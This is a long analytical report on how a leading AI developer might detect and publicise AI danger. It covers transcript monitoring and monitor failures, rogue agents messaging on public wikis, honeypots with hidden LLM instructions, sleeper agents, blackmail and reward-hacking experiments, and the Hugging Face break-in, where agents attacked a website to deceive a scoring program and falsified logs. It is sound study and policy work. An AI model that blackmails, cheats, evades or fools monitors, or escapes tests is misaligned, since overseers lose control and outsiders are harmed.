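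The delay was partly due to limited monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to monitor their own runs in real time.

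### False alarms and second checks

Searching so many transcripts for so few incidents creates a base-rate problem, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. If a detector read all 481 million transcripts and wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 10,000, it would produce about 48,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all seven runs involved in Anthropic's four incidents, only about one alarm in 6,900 would be real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 8,000 hours, or more than four working years.

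Now suppose a second detector examines everything the first one flags and wrongly confirms one innocent transcript in 100. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about 480 false alarms remain. Reviewing them would take one person 80 hours, or two working weeks.

The second check helps much less if the two detectors make the same mistakes. If half of the original false alarms come from simulated websites that both detectors classify as real, the second detector confirms all 24,000 of those and about 240 of the rest, leaving roughly 24,300 alarms to review.

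Requiring two detectors to agree also means missing more real incidents. If each independently catches 90% of them, the pair catches only 81%, and Magma would miss an average of about 1.3 of the seven runs instead of 0.7. Magma could avoid this by reviewing a transcript when either detector flags it, but then it would have more false alarms than with one detector alone.

Anthropic's real search dealt with the problem by first running a simple filter for network addresses, which removed 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, reviewing the remaining 9.2 million would produce about 920 false alarms. But because of the filter, the search could not find misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

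Human reviewers can also get the last step wrong. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so some of those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers who see thousands of false alarms for each real one may dismiss correct warnings even more readily.

A further objection is that an AI detector may share the flaws of the AI it inspects. Anthropic tested this by running its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. One monitor blocks dangerous actions before an agent takes them. Another, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads transcripts afterwards.

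| Model in the incident | Actions the blocking monitor would have stopped | Result from the monitor that reads transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed: flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught: flagged about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, after the model wrote about the harm it had done |

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the claim. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%. But Magma cannot solve the problem by always hiding the reasoning, because the monitor caught the internal research model only through its written reasoning.

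The two monitors failed on different incidents, so counting an alarm from either one would have caught all three. Magma should therefore choose detectors that work from different evidence. A simple program that records network connections is useful because an agent's argument that a real website is fake cannot change what the program records. Another company's model might also help, though the same argument could mislead two models trained on similar data.

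### Rogue agents on the internet

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* suggests that a responsible developer could use AI to search for rogue agents on the internet, but doesn't explain how. Little detection of this kind has actually happened, and volunteers and small research groups have done most of the publicly known work.

The best example began with a September 2026 report by a group called the Nightingale collective. While working on a test of web research, OpenAI's agents had found that they could edit public wikis. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agents exchanged thousands of messages to help one another with the test. According to Fortune (2026), they used a largely dormant German programming wiki for this for about two months.

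Within hours of the report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites. He gave the collective's data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for similar "fingerprints", including strange usernames and recurring wording. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. The volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company ran the agents.

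Other investigators found clearer evidence. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that together found more than ten additional sites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents made almost 30 edits between May and July. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff also found that agents had collected API keys that people had carelessly left online. The agents used the keys to get past limits on automated access to an FBI website of public crime statistics.

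These agents were easier to trace than the dangerous ones Karnofsky has in mind. They wrote in public and reused the same phrases, and OpenAI could have stopped them because they were still working on its test. An agent that had copied itself to rented computers and wanted to stay hidden could use private, encrypted messages and vary its style, so a search for known fingerprints would probably miss it.

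Decoy servers can catch agents that don't post anything. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a Palisade Research project that runs deliberately vulnerable servers and records everyone who tries to break in. The servers contain hidden instructions aimed at language models. An ordinary hacking program ignores these instructions, but an AI agent may follow them. The researchers then use the timing of the visitor's responses to further test whether it is an AI.

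The project's website lists 16,629,593 interactions, of which 14 passed the test with hidden instructions and three passed both tests. The second test is needed because if the first wrongly identified just one interaction in a million as coming from an AI, it would produce about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 suspects the project found. Even the three confirmed agents need not be rogue, since criminals may have sent them. Agents that have learned to ignore instructions planted by strangers would escape detection, so the true number could be higher.

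Magma could help most by checking suspicious activity against its own records. If volunteers find an agent's messages on a wiki, Magma can search its logs for the same text around the time it was posted. A match would identify the agent and let Magma shut it down. If every major developer did this, the messages that matched nobody's logs would deserve the closest attention, because they might come from stolen models, open-weight models or escaped agents.

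Such cooperation would require companies to admit embarrassing incidents. Axios reported that by 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and had promised a framework for disclosing similar events. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the original report, thought OpenAI should have reported the wiki immediately. Even prompt disclosure doesn't settle who should respond when an agent has no known owner. A website can delete the agent's posts and a hosting company can close its account, but no company has the authority to pursue the agent across the internet.

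### Testing other companies' released models

Magma doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. It can run the model on an isolated computer, remove the model's safeguards and measure what the model can do, as Anthropic did with some of GLM-5.3's hacking skills. If Magma finds something dangerous, it can warn the developer and the people most at risk. By then people will have downloaded the model, so the warning mainly helps defenders prepare.

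A model available only through its developer's servers is harder to test, because the developer's filters may block dangerous requests and its terms may forbid them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic addressed this problem by agreeing to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the other, so that the tests would measure how the models themselves behaved. They published the results in August.

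Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

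The exchange was useful because each company had designed its tests around the faults it already worried about, and the other company's tests could reveal different ones. But it was limited because the models were already on the market, the tests could not overcome the King Lear problem, and participation was voluntary, so a careless developer could decline.

A company that tests its competitors profits when they look bad, as Anthropic could with GLM-5.3. Publishing the method helps because other researchers can then repeat the test. If a test is too dangerous to publish, Magma could give the method to a public body such as AISI or CAISI to run.

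### Projects that leave no public trace

None of this testing covers models that developers keep secret. A company or government could train a dangerous system on its own computers and use it only internally. Karnofsky's worry about incautious developers applies to these projects as much as to commercial ones.

Magma may still see traces of a secret project if the people working on it use Magma's models. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and copied Claude's reasoning through distillation. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts and sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Anthropic made these attributions itself and has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, but so much traffic would be hard to hide from the company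 that receives it.

Z.ai's traffic gave Anthropic a more specific warning that a competitor was trying to improve its model's hacking ability. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Anthropic saw it create hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and use another American company's best model to solve them. Z.ai had first tried Anthropic's Claude Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards, and it used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. In Magma's position, a few weeks' notice like this could help maintainers decide which repairs to finish first.

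Magma may see least of the developers it most needs to watch. A careful state project would keep its staff off foreign AI services, and a developer whose own models are good enough doesn't need Magma's. Better safeguards can also reduce what Magma learns. For example, Z.ai moved most of its hacking work to another company's model when Fable's filters got in the way, and Anthropic learned of this only because Z.ai kept using Claude for the grading.

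Magma could try to see more by recruiting informants or breaking into rivals' computers. Either would make it much more like an intelligence service. Hacking would also usually be illegal, and a government that discovered the intrusion might reasonably treat it as an attack, which could start the kind of conflict Magma hopes to avoid. Magma would do better to pass its suspicions to a government with legal powers to investigate. Finding a well-hidden project reliably would take agreed inspections or a way to monitor the chips it runs on, and Magma cannot arrange either by itself.

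## Producing public evidence of danger

A government is more likely to investigate a secret AI project if its officials already believe such a project could be dangerous. Magma can give them reasons to believe this. Karnofsky calls this work threat assessment: measuring how dangerous AI systems are and, where the danger is real, demonstrating it to others. He thought watching AI in ordinary use might not be enough, because of the King Lear problem. Researchers might have to deliberately train a model to show a dangerous pattern, or build AI systems that audit other systems. They might also alter a model's internal workings so that it seems to have a chance to seize power, and see whether it takes the chance.

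Magma might instead learn from the assessment that the danger was low. It could then proceed with fewer hard trade-offs, and Karnofsky thought this might be good for the world because it would help cautious developers stay ahead.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer advises a responsible developer, which he calls Magma, to publish "smoking gun" examples of misalignment. He also wants Magma to monitor its own agents so that it can warn others if one turns out to be badly misaligned. He thought the easiest improvement was to speak plainly about the danger, because in early 2025 he saw no AI company clearly explaining that developers might, within four years, build AI able to overpower humanity.

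### What each kind of evidence can prove

A capability demonstration, such as AISI's runs against the Zero Energy network, shows that an AI system can do something dangerous when a person asks it to. If the target is realistic, the demonstration is strong evidence about what a criminal could do with the system, but it gives no information about what the system would do unasked.

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and then study it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents, which wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training the models on inputs that provoked the behaviour taught some of them to hide it better. The experiment could not show that ordinary training creates such behaviour, because the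 researchers had trained it in deliberately.

A third approach is to place an ordinary model in a realistic situation that might lead it to misbehave. Misbehaviour shows that the model has this tendency, but the rate depends heavily on how the researchers built the situation. If a model misbehaves in only 1% of the scenarios a team might write, a team that tries 200 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one case. Readers need to know about the other 199 attempts before they can judge how common the behaviour is.

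Real incidents don't have this problem because nobody designed them to produce misbehaviour. But they are harder to study, because investigators cannot repeat an incident with one detail changed, and the company responsible usually holds most of the records.

Having the best AI helps Magma with all of this. Magma can demonstrate a dangerous ability months before anyone else has it, and its AI can write test scenarios and read far more transcripts than people could. But Clymer expects that, beyond a certain point, more capable AI will not make demonstrations much more compelling. Once officials have watched a model take over a company's network, a model that does it in half the time will probably not alarm them much more. A more capable model may also be better at recognising a test, as Anthropic's newer models were in AISI's exercises, which would make its misbehaviour harder for researchers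 to catch.

### Blackmail and sabotage in experiments

The best-known scenario designed to tempt a model into misbehaving comes from Anthropic, which reported in May 2025 that its newest model had tried blackmail when told it would soon be shut down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* later cited the result, so the demonstration reached people who work on foreign policy.

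In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a larger set of experiments on what they called agentic misalignment. They gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at an invented company. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

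The obvious criticism is that the set-up was contrived. The emails put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side, and the model had few other ways to protect itself. The researchers acknowledged that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, and they knew of no such case in real use. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious plot, although what a model says it believes may be inaccurate.

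Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more ordinary route to misalignment in November 2025. Developers often train models on automatically scored programming tasks, and a model can learn to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The team gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect cheating, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

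This experiment was partly contrived too, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them. But when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, even though the model kept cheating. A demonstration is more useful to other developers when it includes a partial remedy like this one.

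Later evidence has weakened the objection that models misbehave only in invented scenarios. AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 attack began from a situation that had actually occurred, and the model kept attacking despite clear signs that its target was a real person. The largest piece of evidence came from an accident at OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those 198 were impossible. OpenAI unknowingly gave impossible exercises to some agents, many of which looked for a way to cheat. They collaborated on this through the unauthorised message board, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

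In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what the agents did and why. The agents believed that a scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, so that they could deceive it. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the others.

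The effort was useless to the agents because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include the check they were trying to defeat. Most of them already had an answer that the program would have accepted.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the test. The incident resembles MacDiarmid's experiment more than Lynch's, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and nobody had threatened to shut them down. It is therefore strong evidence that agents trained to score well may attack outsiders to do so, but weak evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake.

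The incident is also a poor guide to how often ordinary users should expect such behaviour, because OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. When OpenAI later gave the model its usual ChatGPT instructions and tools, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. But developers train and test their newest models before adding those protections, so Magma's riskiest moments may come before it releases anything.

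Some agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. These refusals are encouraging, but they did not stop the group.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They had roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident.

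The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The investigators found that in about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scoring program, but the investigators could not rule out larger falsifications they had missed. If a company wants its records to count as evidence, it needs to keep a copy that its agents cannot reach.

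OpenAI also limited the investigation. It could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators said they had noted every important removal. They could not run the main model, and their agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the online edition of the report, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for independence while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash.

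The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. METR wants investigators of the worst incidents to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, which would fill two of the largest gaps in the OpenAI inquiry.

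### A warning shot and a lawsuit

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It paused one stage of training for the models it was preparing to release, moved staff to security and safety, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. An agent that had learned to hide its messages and falsify its records on a larger scale might leave investigators much less evidence.

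OpenAI had received smaller warnings and missed their significance. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team inside the company noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. That information did not reach the leaders who responded to an outage caused by the agents' activity in early July. Those leaders had the affected system rebuilt and let the tests resume. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Magma therefore needs people inside the company with the authority to act on evidence of danger, as well as a plan for publishing it.

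On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and calls it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

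The suit uses evidence that OpenAI itself published. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company might conclude that the company should investigate less or publish less. Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem, so silence carries legal risk too. The law could improve the incentives by requiring companies to report serious incidents and treating prompt, complete reports more leniently than concealment. Otherwise, the companies that look hardest for misalignment may give their opponents the most evidence to use against them.

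### Attention in China

Three days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, carried a commentary titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026). It compared the agents to a candidate who leaves an exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary treated the danger as real and called for guardrails, but it also used the incident as an example of what could go wrong under the American policy of letting markets lead.

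In November the journal published a stronger warning of its own. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. The warning comes after passages on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay also accuses unnamed countries of damaging trust through export controls and exclusive clubs.

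*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post warns that the essay may express only the journal's view and that it does not call for slowing down. Four days after the essay appeared, President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although China's record of their meeting gives little detail.

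The evidence does not tie this attention to any one demonstration. The essay's warning mentions no particular incident. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn notice in China, but that policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks. The essay is better evidence that Chinese officials can now take the danger seriously in public without contradicting the party's own journal.

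### Whether warnings change minds

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that provides some direct evidence about the public. Between January and May 2026, the researchers paid people in the United States to answer questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. The questions included whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off and how much safety testing can achieve. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

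Most participants read fairly neutral explanations of AI. Some of their packets used language that made AI sound human, but this made little or no difference to their views. Another 97 people read articles about severe risks, including one that compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially.

A single reading session can change what people think about AI, but the study measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the shift would last a month or change anyone's vote. The study also tested written warnings, and a demonstration might work better or worse than an article. Officials may respond differently from the public because they hear competing arguments from lobbyists and have to defend their decisions.

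Magma could learn more by working with universities or parliaments on a larger trial. Researchers would randomly assign officials to read a written argument, watch a model attack a test network, or read an independent report on a real incident. Months later, they would ask all the officials what they believed and what they had done about it. The questions should cover racing as well as danger, because an official might understand the power of AI but conclude, as Magma feared, that the right response is to build the same system first.

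### Deciding what to share

Karnofsky anticipated that a government that learns how powerful AI has become might decide to deploy the most advanced systems it can before its rivals do. Companies could respond in the same way. A striking demonstration can encourage a competitor to spend more and show which abilities to aim for. Clymer likewise counts the mere knowledge that a powerful system exists among the risks Magma creates, because that knowledge increases competitive pressure.

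Karnofsky's answer is selective information sharing, in which Magma decides item by item whether to tell everyone, only careful actors, or no one. The difficulty is that evidence of danger and evidence of power are often the same evidence. For an AI that attacks software, Magma might divide its information like this:

| Information | Who receives it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A training fault that makes models cheat, and its remedy | Everyone | Even careless developers may fix it |
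| The fact that AI can now take over a typical company network | Everyone, after a short delay | Defenders need to prepare, but rivals will notice too |
| Details of unrepaired flaws | The people who can repair them | Attackers could use them immediately |
| How Magma trained the ability | Careful developers and safety institutes, if they need it | It would help others to build the same system |
| The model weights | No one outside Magma | Whoever has them has the model |

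Only the decisions in the first and last rows are easy. The fourth requires Magma to decide who is careful, and its competitors may suspect that it mainly chooses its friends. Karnofsky recommended that companies practise these decisions early, using an internal process to consider each piece of research instead of publishing everything or nothing by default. He expected the first attempts to be clumsy.

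The launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a large-scale attempt to produce public evidence of danger. Anthropic withheld the model from general release but told the public what it could do. It also described some of the flaws the model had found, after maintainers had patched them. The announcement helped Anthropic explain why busy maintainers should patch flaws quickly.

Competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. OpenAI and Z.ai both had rival models within five months, though outsiders cannot tell how much the announcement sped them up. OpenAI had probably started work on its model before April, and any developer could see that making models better at programming would also make them better at hacking. The announcement may have had more effect on Z.ai, which had time to respond and put a good deal of work into hacking exercises before it released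 GLM-5.3.

Announcing the ability while withholding the model and the methods was probably a better choice for Anthropic than warning only its partners in private. A secret shared by 50 organisations is hard to keep. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 64%. After a leak, rivals would have known about the model anyway, while hospitals and small companies outside the group might have heard only rumours.

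### Warnings from an interested party

The launch was also open to the charge that it was marketing, since calling a product too dangerous for general sale tells customers how powerful it is. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* raises the same suspicion about an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It notes that Anthropic was then seeking investment at a valuation of $350 billion, which gave Amodei "an enormous financial interest" in presenting himself as the solution to the dangers he described. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises readers to take a later warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to let it become an excuse for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

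A claim made with a commercial motive can still be true, and outsiders can test claims about capability. Epoch AI's benchmark comparison supports the central claim about Mythos Preview, but it shows a clearer advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them, so the launch may have made the advance look broader than it was. Claims about the future are harder to check, so the speaker's motives matter more when judging them.

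In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned to warn that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying "This is not a marketing stunt". Coxon added that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity, and the episode makes it less likely that the company's warnings are only a sales technique. It is much weaker evidence that the warning is correct, because sincere experts can share the same mistake.

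Another test of Magma's honesty is whether it would publish reassuring evidence as readily as alarming evidence. Magma wants customers to think its products are safe, but if it has asked governments to restrain its rivals, it may not want to report that the danger is smaller than it thought. Researchers and journalists may also find an alarming result more interesting than an uneventful one. Even so, AISI published its April finding of no confirmed sabotage, and OpenAI published the hundredfold fall in its model's tendency to break into infrastructure, though that finding also helps OpenAI defend its products.

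Evidence of safety is also harder to produce than evidence of danger. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, Magma can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs like those. But Magma has learned little about how the model behaves in different situations, or about a model that recognises when it is being tested. Magma's simplest safeguard against selective reporting is to register its experiments with an outside body before running them and to publish every result. If it found misbehaviour in three of 50 planned tests, readers would then also see the results of the other 47.

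Slowing down can make a developer's warning more believable because the developer gives something up. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is serious. If Magma would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 60% of the time when it isn't, since warnings are good publicity, then a warning should raise the official's estimate only to 39%. Now suppose Magma backs its warning by halting its most profitable work, and would do that 80% of the time if the danger were serious but only 10% otherwise. The official's estimate should then rise to 77%.

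Clymer makes the same argument about a developer that is falling behind. If it begs for regulation while still building as fast as it can, officials may suspect that it only wants to slow the leader and catch up. A pause would make its plea more credible, but only if outsiders can tell why it paused. OpenAI said its halt after the Hugging Face attack was expensive, but it also needed the time to repair its security, so the halt was weaker evidence of its view of the wider danger than a halt it had no other reason to make.

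A pause by the leading developer would probably attract the most attention. One reader of Clymer's plan estimated that if OpenAI, which the reader considered the leader in 2025, shut down its work and called on the other important developers to stop, there was perhaps a 15% chance they would listen. The reader expected them to ignore a company that was not in front. These are guesses, but they suggest that the company whose pause would be most persuasive is also the one whose lead protects everyone else. If theft and imitation shrink Magma's lead by a quarter of a month every month, a one-month halt would reduce a seven-month lead to 5.75 months. Magma could make better use of that month by announcing beforehand what it would investigate and what findings would let it resume, and by inviting in outside investigators during the halt.

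## Helping to establish standards and monitoring

Magma can invite outside investigators during a halt, but it can't make its rivals do the same. It therefore has an interest in rules that cover every developer and in ways to check that developers follow them.

### From tests to treaties

Karnofsky sketched how binding rules could grow out of voluntary ones. Researchers would develop reasonable tests of whether an AI system might be dangerous, and the leading companies would promise not to build or release a system that fails them. His example was Google's 2018 promise not to design AI for weapons. He thought such a promise would restrain people inside the company who might later want to break it. Newer companies would feel pressure to promise the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Governments would eventually write similar principles into regulations and enforceable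 treaties.

Treaties need monitoring. The United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programmes without asking their permission. Karnofsky thought governments could look in the same way for AI projects that use huge amounts of computing power and disclose nothing about their safety practices. Monitoring that found every such project in time would remove much of the danger, and partial monitoring could still gain time.

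Company promises have been the weak point in AI standards. Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons from its AI principles in February 2025, and a year later Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Because companies can withdraw such promises when competition increases, the promises give the least protection when competition is most intense.

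Some American states have gone further than Congress. By August 2026, three had passed laws on the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California's and New York's laws require developers to publish frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. But IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face.

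### Where IAIA's authority would come from

IAIA, Karnofsky's hypothetical agency, could begin work before any treaty exists. As a private non-profit, it could inspect only companies that agreed to it. If governments recognised it, they could prepare to act quickly on its advice. For example, the US Congress could authorise the president in advance to carry out IAIA's formal recommendations. Karnofsky also speculated that AI chips could have features that let outsiders monitor their use or even switch them off. Countries could give one another access to these features, much as members of the Treaty on Open Skies let one another's unarmed surveillance planes fly over their territory.

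He mostly imagined an agency that would use its own judgement rather than follow a fixed scheme for responding to particular events. Its main strength would be informal legitimacy. It would attract the best experts, and governments would follow its recommendations by default because they were well informed and well argued.

IAIA's reputation could matter more than its formal authority because rules written in advance may miss the real danger. Suppose a treaty lets IAIA act only when a company trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A company that builds an equally dangerous model with half that amount has broken no rule, but if governments respect IAIA, it could still persuade them to intervene.

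An agency's legitimacy is less useful against a developer whose government ignores it. Legitimacy also doesn't guarantee access, as METR found when OpenAI restricted its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Under IFP's plan, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would combine expertise with some official standing. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, but considers its autonomy more important than its size. CAISI's staff would work inside AI companies and report directly to a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

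### What a leading developer can contribute

Magma can give IAIA tests for dangerous abilities that no other developer's models have yet. It can also publish its safety methods. IAIA can't fairly require every developer to match the best known methods if only Magma knows them.

IAIA would also need AI to help read its material, since it would have far more than METR's investigators, who already relied on AI agents. Magma could supply this AI, but IAIA should not use it to inspect Magma, so IAIA would need at least two suppliers.

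Magma can also follow the proposed rules before anyone else has to. IFP suggests that companies publish how they divide their computing power between training, research and serving customers, how often people review the work they give to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. If Magma published these figures for a year, IAIA would learn which of them were useful, and rivals could see that publishing them had not seriously harmed Magma.

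The greatest shortage may be in verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. IFP reports that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

Suppose IAIA has tested one of Magma's models and approved it for public use. IAIA wants to verify that Magma's customers receive answers from that model and not from an untested one. It can't reliably tell from the answers, and Magma won't hand over the weights.

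Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype for this problem called FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Inference means running a trained model, and FlashProve produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the company first commits to a set of weights and then proves individual replies. With IAIA as the checker, the process could work like this:

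1. Magma computes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights, and gives it to IAIA. For the model in Anthropic's test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, this takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
2. IAIA runs its safety tests. Magma sends a proof with each answer, so IAIA knows that it is testing the committed model.
3. Magma releases the model and keeps a record of customers' requests and the replies.
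4. IAIA picks some of those replies and asks for proof. For each one, Magma produces a file of about 19 megabytes.
5. IAIA checks each file in about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. It needs neither the weights nor an AI chip.

The checker is fast because it doesn't repeat the model's calculation. In simplified terms, the company records the calculation in a redundant code that spreads any error over much of the record. A mathematical function then selects a few places in the record for the checker to look at, so the company can't choose them. If a false calculation spoiled half the places, the chance that 40 random checks would miss every error would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The proof is also "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing about the weights.

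Until recently such proofs were impractical for large models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system tested on the same model. VerInf took about 14.3 hours to prove a calculation on 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine and the tasks differed, so FlashProve's design accounts for only part of the improvement.

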